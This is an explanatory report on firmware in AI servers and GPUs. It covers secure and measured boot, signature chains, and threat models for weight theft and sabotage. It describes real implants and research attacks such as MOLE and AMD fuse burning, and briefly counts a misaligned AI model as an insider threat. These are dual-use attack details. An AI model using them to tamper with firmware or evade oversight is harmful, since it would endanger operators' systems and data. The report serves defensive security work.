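# Firmware in AI hardware: how it is verified, updated and attacked

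## What firmware is and where it sits in an AI server

Firmware is code that starts a device and controls its hardware. The device stores it in its own non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Almost every electronic device contains firmware, according to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A computer needs firmware because its working memory is empty when the power comes on, and the processor cannot yet reach the drive that holds the operating system. Firmware prepares the hardware so that the operating system can load, and much of it then keeps running beneath the operating system.

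A server has many firmware programs, though many people picture only one per computer, the BIOS of older PCs. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft NIST guideline that became final in 2018, puts the number of microcontrollers (small self-contained processors) with programmable firmware at "tens or hundreds", depending on the system. Machines that train or run AI models have even more, because they are ordinary servers with accelerators attached. Accelerators are chips built for machine-learning arithmetic, most often data-centre GPUs.

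### Memory that holds fixed or nearly fixed instructions

Firmware and its settings sit mainly in four kinds of memory. What matters for security is who can write to each kind, and when.

| Memory | How the contents get there | Who can change them later | Example in an AI server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | The chip maker builds them into the circuit pattern | Nobody; a correction means a new chip | The boot ROM, the first code a chip runs |
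| Fuses | A manufacturer burns single bits electrically, once | Anyone who can still command the fuse circuit, in one direction only | The identity key inside an NVIDIA H100 GPU |
| EEPROM | A controller writes them, often byte by byte | Any controller with write access, up to about a million times | Some GPU settings; the configuration chip on a memory module |
| Flash chip | A controller erases a whole block, then writes it | An administrator with an update tool, the management controller, or someone with physical access, often around 10,000 times | The firmware that starts the main processors |

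This kind of fuse is a thin line of silicon. A voltage across it permanently changes its resistance, and the chip reads the change as a bit. EEPROM and flash store each bit as electric charge on an insulated part of a transistor, so a controller can erase it. Flash is a dense type of EEPROM that can't efficiently erase single bytes, so it suits whole firmware images, while plain EEPROM suits small settings.

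Programmers call a value "hard-coded" when they write it into the code itself instead of a settings file. Regenscheid treats hard-coded data as part of the code, which changes whenever the firmware image changes. The next update can therefore remove a password hard-coded into firmware on a flash chip, but a public key hard-coded into a boot ROM stays for the life of the chip.

Fuses fall between these cases. An unburned fuse remains writable until something locks it, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack that exploited this on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. AMD had blocked software from reading the most sensitive fuses but had not properly blocked writing to them, so code running on the processor's built-in security controller could burn more bits into a chip years after it left the factory. In one version of the attack, Shen and Qin burned in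 their own public key, after which the chip accepted firmware they had signed.

Servers also use small programmable logic chips (CPLDs and FPGAs) to connect and sequence other parts. An engineer configures their circuits by loading a file, which can be replaced later. Regenscheid counts these chips among the devices with firmware and warns that a corrupted one can leave the whole machine inoperable.

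Neither an attacker nor the manufacturer can rewrite a boot ROM. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), a study that used AI agents to look for bugs in security chips, notes that a flaw in boot ROM or in the circuit design persists in every device already deployed. Manufacturers therefore tend to keep the permanent part small and put the rest of the firmware on flash chips, where they can repair it. Because flash is rewritable, the device needs a way to tell the manufacturer's code from anyone else's.

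### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The basic tool is the hash, a short number of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The widely used function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a 64-digit hexadecimal number that begins 2cf24dba. It turns "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3, though the two words differ by a single bit. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file, so the 32-byte hash can identify a firmware image of many megabytes.

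A hash stored beside the image proves little, because an attacker who replaces the image can also replace the hash. A digital signature solves this problem by tying the hash to a secret signing key that only the manufacturer holds. The manufacturer gives out a matching public key. Small numbers are enough to show the arithmetic of RSA, one common scheme. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, the signing key 7, and the image's hash 5.

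- To sign, the manufacturer raises 5 to the 7th power, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. That remainder is the signature.
- To check, a device raises 14 to the 3rd power, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 5. This matches the hash that the device has calculated from the image, so it accepts the image.

If someone alters the image so that its hash becomes 6, the old signature still yields 5 and the check fails. Making a valid signature for 6 requires the signing key. Anyone could find that key by trial with numbers this small, but real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long. The device needs only the public key, so an attacker who takes the device apart and reads that key still cannot sign anything.

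A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. Certificates usually come in chains, in which the key in one certificate verifies the signature on the next. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced the chain for NVIDIA's H100 GPU and found five certificates: the root, one for the GPU model, one for the NVIDIA authority that provisions chips, one for the individual GPU, and one for the key with which that GPU signs attestation reports (statements about the firmware it started with). The root certificate is signed only with its own key. Anybody can make a certificate that way, so the signature doesn't prove that the certificate is NVIDIA's. The checking software therefore discards the copy that the GPU's driver supplies and uses one it already holds.

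Every such chain starts with something that nobody checks, called a root of trust. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* defines it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted." In a chip, it is typically the boot ROM together with a public key stored in the ROM or in fuses. If either is wrong, every later check can pass without showing that the firmware is trustworthy.

A seller who says a server "verifies its firmware" may mean secure boot or measured boot, so it helps buyers to ask which. In secure boot, the boot ROM checks the signature on the next stage of code and runs it only if the signature is valid. That stage then checks the one after it. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and records the hash before handing over control.

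If somebody changes one bit of the start-up code on a server's flash chip, the secure boot check fails, and the machine stops or falls back on a spare copy. With measured boot alone, the machine starts normally and runs the altered code, but the recorded hash no longer matches the reference value, which is the published hash that the approved version should produce. The record is useless unless somebody compares the two hashes. Many machines use both secure boot and measured boot.

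Neither procedure catches the manufacturer's own mistakes, because an image with a bug can still carry a valid signature and produce the expected hash. MacDonald and colleagues describe one such bug in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. Its firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender had the privilege to issue them, and in the worst case a sender could read or write memory at will.

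### One server, from power-on to a running model

NVIDIA publishes a list of the firmware in its DGX B300, a server with eight GPUs. The *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* has fifteen entries for the motherboard tray and six for the GPU tray. Judging by the part names, the parts come from at least six manufacturers, including Broadcom for the switches that connect the parts, Delta for the power supplies and Micron for some of the drives. The *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, which covers a sister model, adds signal repeaters from Astera Labs and drives from Samsung and Kioxia.

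These lists undercount the firmware in a server because one entry, such as the GPU's start-up firmware, can cover eight chips. They also omit the configuration chips on the memory modules, and they leave out boot ROMs because nobody can update them.

When a server receives mains power, the power supplies and programmable logic chips start first and switch on the other parts in order. Their firmware cannot read the model or its data, but it can stop the machine, and the power supply firmware may be able to damage the hardware.

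The baseboard management controller (BMC) starts next, before the main processors. It is a small computer on the server's board, with its own processor, memory, operating system and network connection, and it runs whether or not the server does. Firmware file sizes give an idea of its complexity. For the switch trays in its larger rack systems, NVIDIA lists about 65 MB for the BMC's firmware, 17 MB for the main processor's start-up firmware and 225 KB for the firmware of the chip that checks signatures.

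InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* explains that an administrator can use the management controller to turn the server on and off, open a remote console, change the hardware configuration and replace firmware while the operating system is down. An intruder who controls the management controller can do the same. On the DGX B300, updating firmware through the controller requires its network address, a user name and a password, according to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*. Updates can also be sent from the server's own operating system. In either case, the firmware image must pass a signature check before a chip accepts it.

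The server has more than one of these controllers. The GPU tray has a second, which NVIDIA lists as the HMC, and the BlueField network card has a third. NVIDIA's *CEC and BMC Firmware Operations* describes how to update the card's controller and a separate security chip on the same card. An audit of "the BMC" may have covered only one of the three controllers.

The main processors in the DGX B300 are Intel Xeon 6776Ps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6 selected as host CPU for Nvidia DGX Rubin NVL8* (2026). A processor's microcode translates the more complicated machine instructions into steps that the circuits can carry out. The factory version is permanent, but the processor can take a patch, which must be reloaded at every start because it is lost whenever the power goes off.

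On AMD servers, according to Shen and Qin, the microcode patch sits on the motherboard's flash chip with the rest of the start-up code, and the machine loads it during boot. An administrator can also apply a newer patch while the system is running. Intel servers work in a broadly similar way. Microcode determines what the processor's instructions do, so malicious microcode could in principle alter any computation on that processor, including a security check.

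In AMD's design, a small ARM processor on the same chip as the main processor runs the first code. It starts from its own boot ROM, checks and loads further firmware from the flash chip, and prepares the hardware, including working memory. It also manages the keys that encrypt memory in AMD's version of confidential computing, which is hardware protection meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator.

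The UEFI firmware, the modern successor to the BIOS, handles most of a server's start-up. NVIDIA's lists call it SBIOS. To set up working memory, the start-up code reads a small EEPROM on each memory module, where the manufacturer has recorded the module's capacity and timing. The EEPROM holds only data, but the start-up code acts on that data, so a false capacity figure can distort the machine's memory map. The UEFI firmware then finds the attached devices and loads the operating system, often after its own signature check, called UEFI Secure Boot.

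Two features of the boot firmware matter for security. First, it may run code stored in an "expansion ROM" on a network card or GPU. The main processor executes this code, so a compromised card can affect much more than the card itself. Second, part of the firmware stays in memory after the operating system has started. Regenscheid gives the example of the code for System Management Mode, a processor mode with more privilege than the operating system. Code in that mode can generally read and alter anything in the server's main memory, and the operating system cannot inspect that code.

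Meanwhile, the GPUs have begun their own start-up. Each GPU board has a VBIOS, which contains its start-up firmware and settings. The Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* page describes it as a series of images, which permanent code on the GPU reads to start several internal microcontrollers before the operating system's driver loads. According to comments by Joel Fernandes in a patch to the Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs, most of the GPU is unusable until this step finishes, so the driver has to wait. The start-up order changed with NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the H100 and the B300. The new sequence centres on a controller called the FSP, which the Linux kernel documentation covers on its *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* page.

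NVIDIA publishes little about the H100's main internal controllers, so Gu and colleagues worked out what they do partly by intercepting traffic between the driver and the chip. The Foundation Security Processor checks the signatures on the other controllers' code. The GPU System Processor initialises the chip and manages its resources. A third controller, SEC2, appears to be the only part with access to the identity key in the fuses. Gu and colleagues base this partly on NVIDIA's patents and say it is unclear exactly how the controllers divide the work.

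The driver reads the System Processor's firmware from the server's drive and sends it over at start-up. It is still firmware even though it is stored on a drive, but someone who inspects only the flash chip on the GPU board will miss it.

These controllers are close to the most valuable data in the machine, the model's weights and the users' data. A GPU can compute only on unencrypted data, so both are unencrypted in its memory while it works, even under confidential computing. The System Processor can move data in and out of that memory, so malicious firmware on it could presumably copy or change the weights.

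By now the operating system is running, and an operator loads a model. The weights come from solid-state drives or over the network. A drive's firmware handles every block the drive stores and can return data that differs from what the server wrote. A network card's firmware handles all the traffic through the card and can copy it elsewhere or alter it in transit. Regenscheid lists both as uses of a compromised card. If the server encrypts files and network connections before handing them over, the firmware in the drive and the card can still withhold or corrupt the data but can't read it.

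That kind of encryption ends at the main processor, which has to decrypt the weights before sending them to the GPUs. On the way, the weights may pass through switches that have their own firmware, and they are unencrypted unless the operator has turned on confidential computing. During the run, the GPUs exchange intermediate results through NVSwitch chips, which are also on NVIDIA's list.

### What does not count as firmware tampering

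Firmware tampering changes the code or settings in these memories. A malicious circuit is a change that someone makes to the chip itself, during design or at the factory. Hashing the firmware doesn't reveal the circuit because the image is unaltered, updates can't remove it, and every signature check runs on the altered chip. The GPU Rowhammer attacks that researchers published in 2025 and 2026 fit neither category, because they flip bits in a GPU's working memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows of memory cells and leave the firmware on the flash chip unchanged.

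## Deciding what is at stake: what control of firmware gives an attacker

Before choosing defences for a server like the DGX B300, its owner has to decide what an attacker could gain by controlling the firmware and which attackers could take control of it. Security engineers call this a threat model. The choice of defence depends on it because encryption that stops a thief, for example, does nothing against somebody who wants to wreck the machine.

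### What an attacker gains

An attacker who controls a GPU's firmware could presumably copy the model's unencrypted weights, which are the obvious target, along with users' prompts. Prompts are easier to smuggle out because text is small, while the weights of a large model can take up a terabyte.

Some attackers would rather change a model's results than steal its weights. Firmware that can write to GPU memory could alter the model's answers to a few chosen inputs and leave the rest unchanged. Operators would struggle to notice, since a language model's answers often vary from run to run and few people check them against a second machine. During training, a small corruption would look much like an ordinary hardware fault.

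Malicious firmware also survives the usual clean-up after a break-in. Administrators wipe the drives and reinstall the operating system, but neither step touches the flash chips where firmware is stored. Malicious start-up code can then infect the new system, and on a rented server it can still be there when the next customer takes over.

Destroying devices takes the least skill, because overwriting the start-up code with garbage is enough to stop many of them from starting. Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the US network company Lumen, reported in 2024 that more than 600,000 routers belonging to one American internet provider had stopped working within 72 hours in October 2023. Somebody had apparently overwritten their firmware, and the customers needed new routers. A GPU server costs far more than a router and takes longer to replace.

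An attacker can also make the machine misreport its own state. Administrators normally check a device's firmware version by querying the device, and the reply comes from the firmware itself. An implant (malicious code hidden in a device) can return the version number of the clean release, which makes theft, sabotage and persistence much harder to discover.

### Which protections would survive

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest argument for protecting firmware first. It is a draft from a non-profit task force that works with security staff from AI companies. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that the US research institute RAND proposed in 2024. The draft requires accelerators to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, because "firmware implements all other security mechanisms." An attacker who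 can modify the firmware can switch off the accelerator's memory isolation, attestation and encrypted data paths.

An attacker who controls an accelerator's firmware can defeat nearly all the protections inside it. Firmware configures the hardware that keeps the host server out of protected memory, so altered firmware can let the host back in. Data is also decrypted inside the accelerator, where firmware manages the keys or at least the decrypted data. The attacker can't use firmware to change the boot ROM or properly locked fuses. If the boot ROM hashes the next stage before running it, altered code in that stage can't undo the hash. But this only catches firmware changed before start-up. If an attacker exploits a bug to take over genuine firmware while it is running, the hash will still be correct.

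The claim is too broad for a whole data centre, and some of the draft's own controls are counterexamples. The draft puts the most valuable models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks whose hardware limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues intend this limit to hold even if every other measure fails. They leave the exact limit open. If it were 100 kilobytes per second, a thief who controlled every GPU in the enclave and used the whole link would need about 116 days to extract a one-terabyte model (a trillion parameters at one byte each).

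The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the enclave's legitimate output, as the draft acknowledges, so it does little to protect prompts or a short description of a research result. Whatever enforces the cap also must not depend on firmware that the same attacker can change. A programmable switch would have its own firmware, but a physically slow link would avoid most of the problem.

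The draft also requires two network encryptors from different suppliers, one after the other, on every connection between sites. If an attacker breaks the firmware in one, the other still encrypts the traffic.

None of this stops sabotage, but an operator could catch altered results by repeating a sample of the work on machines with different firmware. Offline copies of the weights and a stock of spare parts would limit the damage if an attacker destroyed the weights or the hardware. The threat model should therefore include, for each asset that matters, at least one safeguard that still works when an attacker controls the accelerator's firmware.

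### MOLE: hostile firmware inside a GPU

In *MOLE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2025) put their own firmware on the microcontroller inside Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and small computer boards. They used it to read data that the rest of the system was supposed to keep secret.

Their target was the trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a computer that even the operating system cannot read. Several research designs, including StrongBox, CAGE and MyTEE, extend this protection to GPUs while keeping the amount of trusted code small. In these designs, data stays encrypted while the operating system or the GPU driver can reach it. Once trusted code decrypts the data for the GPU, hardware blocks everything except the GPU from accessing that memory. The designs do not account for the microcontroller, which schedules the GPU's work and which the hardware treats as part of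 the GPU.

The attacker needs control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, but no physical access to the device. Controlling the kernel lets the attacker choose which firmware file the microcontroller loads. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025), which proposes a way to check the signature on this firmware, also assumes an attacker with kernel control but no physical access.

Lu and colleagues built up the attack in small experiments:

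- They changed the firmware so that it wrote a marker value into ordinary memory when the GPU reset. The marker appeared, which meant that nothing had verified the firmware.
- They did the same with memory that belonged to the trusted execution environment. The marker appeared there too.
- By reverse engineering, they found that the microcontroller receives one signal when a task arrives and another when it finishes. This let them run hostile code at the moment a task was submitted.

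In the full attack, the phone GPU's altered firmware loads at start-up, waits until trusted code has decrypted the data, and reads it directly from protected memory. According to Hasan's summary, this steals data at over 40 megabytes per second, and the attacker could also change the results of AI models, for instance by flipping a classification, with negligible slowdown.

Adding a signature check to fix this would enlarge the trusted code, because the check has to be part of it. Lu and colleagues count about 5,000 lines of trusted code in a typical small design and 60,000 lines of firmware-related code, so adding all of it would destroy the design's main advantage. They also found that the firmware reaches users through a loose supply chain. Arm gives it to device makers under non-disclosure agreements, some of whom post it on GitHub. The source code is closed, so users have no practical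 way to audit what they download.

Hasan writes that the weakness affects cloud accelerators as well as phones, but there is little evidence for this. In *SoK*, a survey of 51 protected-accelerator designs, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate designs that rely on the main processor to guard the accelerator from those that build the controls into the accelerator itself. CAGE and MyTEE belong to the first group, and NVIDIA's H100, which checks the signatures on its controllers' code, belongs to the second. Lu and colleagues note that AMD does not allow modified firmware on its equivalent scheduler either. MOLE's first step, loading an unsigned file, should therefore fail on both the H100 and AMD's scheduler.

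The controller's position does carry over, because NVIDIA's System Processor also schedules work and manages resources inside the protected area. An attacker who found a serious bug in its signed firmware, or stole NVIDIA's signing key, could gain roughly the access that MOLE starts with. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-45198* (2026) describes a bug of this kind in GPU firmware. The firmware used a pointer, a record of where data is stored, from memory that an untrusted kernel could change, so an attacker who controlled the kernel could corrupt the firmware's data without replacing the firmware.

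### Implants found in real machines

MOLE is a laboratory attack. Few firmware implants have been publicly documented in the wild, and most of those were in drives, PCs and network equipment.

Securelist, the research blog of the Russian security company Kaspersky, described the best-known case in 2015. A group that Kaspersky named Equation had a module that could reprogram the firmware in more than a dozen brands of hard drive, including Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba. The infection survived reformatting the disk and reinstalling the operating system, and it could store data in an area of the disk hidden from the operating system. According to EFF, a US digital-rights group, Reuters quoted an anonymous former employee of the US National Security Agency who said the agency had developed the malware.

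Researchers found the tool that installed the implant, but nobody has publicly documented the implant itself, according to *Drive Firmware Security*. In comments under Kaspersky's post, the company's Costin Raiu explained that this is because drives have a standard command for writing firmware but none for reading it back, so an investigator can't easily check a drive. Rewriting the firmware doesn't always help either, because some areas stay unchanged, and in one case the update failed because the drive was "already the latest version". The older of the two known installers is dated June 2010, nearly five years before Kaspersky published.

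In 2018 the Slovak company ESET reported LoJax, which it called the first UEFI rootkit (malware that hides its own presence) found in a real attack. ESET attributed it to Sednit, a group that the US government links to Russian military intelligence. The attackers' tool copied the UEFI firmware from the flash chip, added a malicious module and wrote the result back. This worked where the manufacturer had misconfigured the chip's write protection. Each time the computer started, the module put a small program back on the Windows drive.

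MoonBounce, which Kaspersky reported in January 2022, was harder to spot. Its makers altered an existing component of the UEFI firmware instead of adding one, and the later stages ran only in memory, so they left nothing on the drive. Kaspersky found it on a single machine and attributed it to APT41, a Chinese-speaking group, but could not establish how the attackers got in.

The case closest to an AI server is iLOBleed. In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported finding this implant in the management controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. The implant repeatedly wiped the servers' disks. When an administrator tried to update the controller's firmware, the implant blocked the update and falsely reported that the update had succeeded. One visible clue was that the login page's design did not match the firmware version it displayed.

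In September 2025, Cisco said that attackers had modified the start-up firmware of some of its older ASA 5500-X firewalls so that their access survived restarts and software upgrades. Cisco had seen this only on models without secure boot. AI data centres also use a lot of network equipment, and the firmware in an old firewall can be easier to change than the firmware in a new GPU.

### The disputed Supermicro report

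The most famous claim about compromised servers, which has never been publicly proven, comes from *The Big Hack*, an October 2018 article in *Bloomberg Businessweek*. It reported that Chinese military operatives had planted tiny chips on server boards made for the US company Supermicro. According to the article, the chips reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and gave the attackers access through the management controller. Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous sources.

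Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's statements. Supermicro hired an outside firm, which tested a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and in 2021 published a longer version with more sources and further allegations. Supermicro rejected that version too, and nobody has produced one of the alleged chips.

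At a conference in December 2018, the researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small device that changed the management controller's firmware as it travelled from the flash chip to the processor. This shows that somebody could build such a chip, but not whether anyone put one in Supermicro's boards. A buyer can reasonably keep added hardware in the threat model while treating the 2018 story about Supermicro as unproven.

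### Why the absence of known accelerator implants proves little

No implant in the firmware of an AI accelerator is publicly known. This is more reassuring the more likely researchers would be to find one. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that such an implant exists at 10%. If researchers would find and publish 90% of such implants, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 1%. If they would find and publish only 5%, it should fall only to about 9.5%.

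The true detection rate for accelerators is probably much closer to the second figure. ESET and Kaspersky had software on customers' PCs that could read UEFI firmware, but GPU firmware is mostly closed, so outsiders can inspect far less of it. RAND reports in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

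There are also reasons to think such implants are rare. Kaspersky's *Indestructible malware by Equation cyberspies is out there* points out that every hard drive model is different, which makes the work slow and expensive, and that even Equation probably used its module only a few times. Modern GPUs also check firmware signatures, which makes implants harder to install. And an attacker who can steal an engineer's password may not need an implant. But AI companies buy identical GPUs by the thousand, so an attacker who broke one model could reuse that work on all of them.

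### Attackers by access and budget

RAND's report sorts attacks into five categories by the money, people and time behind them, and defines a security level (SL) to match each. SL1 should stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and SL2 a lone professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders with about ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million. SL4 should stop ordinary operations by leading state agencies with around 100 people, a year and up to $10 million.

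SL5 covers attacks that are top priorities for those agencies. The 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues assumes an attack on the same scale as RAND does, with about 1,000 people working for years on up to $1 billion, and with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. RAND looked only at theft of weights, while the draft also includes the integrity and availability of models and research. It classes a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider, but has no measures specific to it yet.

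These budgets can mislead in two ways. A state that already has an unpublished bug and the infrastructure to exploit it spends little to attack one more target, as RAND stresses, so the cost of developing an attack from scratch overstates what that state would spend. AI is also changing what attackers with small budgets can do. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI available in April 2026 made hacking ability much more widely accessible than the language models of 2025 had, even to people with no special expertise. A defence that RAND's experts thought adequate against criminals in 2024 may no longer be adequate.

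In attacks on firmware, the attacker's access often matters more than their budget. A remote criminal usually starts with a stolen password or a management controller left open to the internet. The criminal can then try to replace any firmware that an administrator could update, and will mostly succeed where signature checks are absent or broken. The most likely motive is extortion, for which a threat to disable a thousand servers may be worth as much as stolen model weights.

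A cloud tenant who rents a whole server controls its operating system and so already has the access that MOLE requires. Changes that one tenant makes to the management controller may even pass to the next, as the Cloudborne research of 2019 showed. A tenant on a shared server has to break out first. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes one way to do this, a Rowhammer attack called GPUBreach that also exploits flaws in the driver. It took over a whole computer through an NVIDIA workstation card in under 20 seconds. An attacker with that control could then try to change the firmware.

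Insiders may not need to exploit a bug, because they can have administrator passwords, official update tools and a key to the server room. RAND's experts disagreed about many things but generally agreed that insiders are a major risk. Physical access increases that risk because manufacturers don't promise to stop someone who puts a probe on the board. Commercial threat models for accelerators exclude physical attacks, as Thiergart and colleagues point out.

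A supplier's staff can go further, because whoever controls the signing key can make hostile firmware that every device accepts, and whoever can alter the chip design can put a backdoor below all the checks. This applies to the maker of a power supply or a network card as well as to NVIDIA, though each can directly change only its own parts.

States can use any of these routes, whether by recruiting an insider, pressuring a supplier or intercepting a delivery. RAND warns that its assessments mostly assume a foreign state acting in secret, and that a company will find it much harder to protect its weights from its own country's intelligence service. The experts also agreed least about what the most capable attackers can do, particularly through supply chains and physical access. Those are two of the main routes to firmware, so an owner planning for these attackers must rely on the weakest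 estimates.

| Attacker | Typical resources | Usual access | Firmware within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote criminal | Up to $1 million | Stolen passwords, exposed management controllers | Management controller, UEFI firmware and drives, if signature checks are missing or flawed |
| Cloud tenant | The rental fee, plus skill or a known bug | Own code on the server | On a whole rented server, whatever the operating system can update; on a shared one, little without a break-out |
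| Insider | Little money | Passwords, update tools, the server room | All updatable firmware, including flash chips by direct contact, subject to signature checks |
| Supplier | Its normal engineering budget | Source code, signing keys, factory | All firmware in its own parts, including the boot ROM of new chips |
| State | Up to $1 billion | Any of the above, plus unpublished bugs | Potentially all of it |

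## Checking signatures when the machine starts

Most of the attackers described above have to make a device run firmware that its manufacturer never signed. Secure boot exists to stop that. On a typical chip it works like this:

1. The power comes on and the processor begins running the boot ROM, because the circuit gives it nowhere else to begin.
2. The boot ROM copies the next stage of firmware from the flash chip into memory inside the processor, along with a signature and the manufacturer's public key.
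3. The boot ROM hashes the public key and compares the result with a hash in the fuses. If the two differ, somebody has supplied another key, and start-up stops.
4. The boot ROM hashes the firmware and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash.
5. If the signature is valid, the boot ROM shuts off access to any secrets that later code doesn't need and jumps to the first instruction of the new stage.

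The new stage holds a public key for the stage after it and checks that stage in the same way, and so on up to the operating system.

Without the copy made in step 2, the boot ROM would check the firmware on the flash chip and then read it again to run it, and an attacker could swap the contents between the two reads. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use bug. An attacker who has the board can try other methods, such as disturbing the power supply so that the processor skips the comparison, but none of the failures described below needs physical access.

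### A worked example with a 16 MiB image

SHA-384 reduces a 16 MiB firmware image to a 48-byte hash, and the manufacturer signs that hash. The length of the signature depends on the signing algorithm, not on the size of the image.

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | What a forger would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-3072 | 384 bytes, plus a short exponent | 384 bytes | Factor a 3,072-bit number |
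| ECDSA P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | Solve a hard problem on an elliptic curve |
| LMS | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes | Break a hash function |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Solve a hard problem on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions |

A large quantum computer could break RSA and ECDSA. Cryptographers designed LMS and ML-DSA to resist attacks by such a computer. The LMS figures are for a version with 24-byte hashes and a limit of 32,768 signatures per key.

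Fuses take up space on the chip, so they usually hold the hash of a public key instead of the key itself. An ML-DSA-87 public key would fill 20,736 fuses, while a SHA-384 hash of any key fills 384. The full key can be stored on the flash chip, because an attacker who replaces it can't make another key whose hash matches the one in the fuses.

If an attacker flips one of the image's 134 million bits, about half of the 384 bits in the hash change, so the signature no longer matches and the device refuses to run the image. If the flipped bit is in the public key, the check fails earlier, when the device compares the key with the fuses. Accidental changes fail the same checks, so a single worn-out memory cell can stop a machine from starting unless the machine has a spare copy of the firmware.

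An attacker who can burn fuses can't easily turn the manufacturer's key hash into the hash of another key. About 192 of the hash's 384 bits are already burned, which can't be undone. The attacker would need a key whose hash also has all of those bits set, and finding one would take about 2^192 attempts. Blank fuse slots are far more dangerous, since an attacker can burn any hash into them.

A valid signature doesn't show that the firmware is recent. An old image with a known bug passes the check unless the device also keeps a version counter.

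### The start-up chain of the NVIDIA H100

The H100 applies this scheme across several processors, and on many boards the chain begins outside the GPU. An external root of trust comes first if the board has one, followed by the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and SEC2. Gu and colleagues take this order from an NVIDIA engineer's post on the company's developer forum. The external root of trust is Microchip's CEC1736, a small controller. It and the FSP's boot ROM both check the FSP's firmware, so altered firmware would have to pass checks on two separate chips.

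The System Processor's firmware then arrives from the server's drive:

- The driver places two signed images in ordinary host memory, a small loader and the main firmware.
- The driver sends the FSP a message with the loader's address, its hash, a public key and a signature.
- The FSP copies the loader into the GPU, checks its signature and lets it run.
- The loader copies the main firmware into GPU memory, checks it in turn and starts it.

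Confidential computing treats the host as a potential attacker, yet here the host supplies the image, the signature and the key. This is safe only if the FSP compares the key with something the host can't change, presumably a value in ROM or fuses. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the host could sign their own image and supply the matching key.

Much of this account rests on indirect evidence, because the firmware inside the GPU is closed.

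| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The external chip and the FSP's boot ROM check the FSP's firmware | Documented in the NVIDIA engineer's forum post |
| The driver hands the signed loader to the FSP | Observed in the driver, whose source code is open |
| The FSP and the loader verify the signatures | Inferred from the driver's behaviour and NVIDIA's descriptions |
| The System Processor starts SEC2 | Stated in the forum post, but the hand-over happens out of sight inside the chip |
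| On the newer Blackwell GPUs, SEC2 can start the System Processor | Inferred from the driver's code |

NVIDIA's own accounts also conflict. Its engineers said in a talk that the FSP switches on confidential computing and produces attestation reports, while its patents describe SEC2 doing both. Gu and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is fair for a customer who has decided to trust NVIDIA, but an auditor would need to know which firmware to examine.

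### Host-loaded firmware with no check

Arm's Mali GPUs also receive firmware from the host's drive, but the systems that MOLE attacked did not verify it. Hasan proposes a design called FAARM that adds this check in the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor, which the operating system cannot modify.

The manufacturer ships the firmware with a signed manifest that gives its version and hash. When the driver asks to load the firmware, the secure monitor hashes it with SHA-256, verifies an ECDSA P-256 signature, checks the version number, writes the firmware into the GPU controller's memory and locks that memory. The secure monitor does all of this itself, so the operating system can't interfere between the time the firmware is checked and the time it is used.

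In Hasan's measurements, the hash and signature check took an average of 1.34 milliseconds over 100 runs and the lock took 0.22, for a total of 1.56. A GPU typically needs more than 100 milliseconds to initialise, so this would add less than 2% to that time. The prototype rejected all 50 tampered images and all 50 outdated ones.

These figures come from an emulation in Google Colab, a cloud service for running Python, with no Mali GPU. The version counter was a file, and the lock was software. The results show that the logic works, but they are little evidence of the overhead on a phone's processor or of whether a real GPU's memory can be locked this way. The version check is also flawed because it accepts only a version higher than the last one accepted. A device that followed it literally would load its firmware once and reject the same firmware at the next start. Accepting an equal version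 too would fix this.

### Caliptra, an open root of trust

NVIDIA's FSP and AMD's security processor are closed designs, and each company had to secure its own. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in 2022 as a shared alternative. Caliptra is a block of circuitry with its own small RISC-V processor, boot ROM and cryptographic engines, which a manufacturer builds into a larger chip. The hardware design and the firmware are both public, so outsiders can check them, which is partly why MacDonald and colleagues could look for the privilege bug described earlier.

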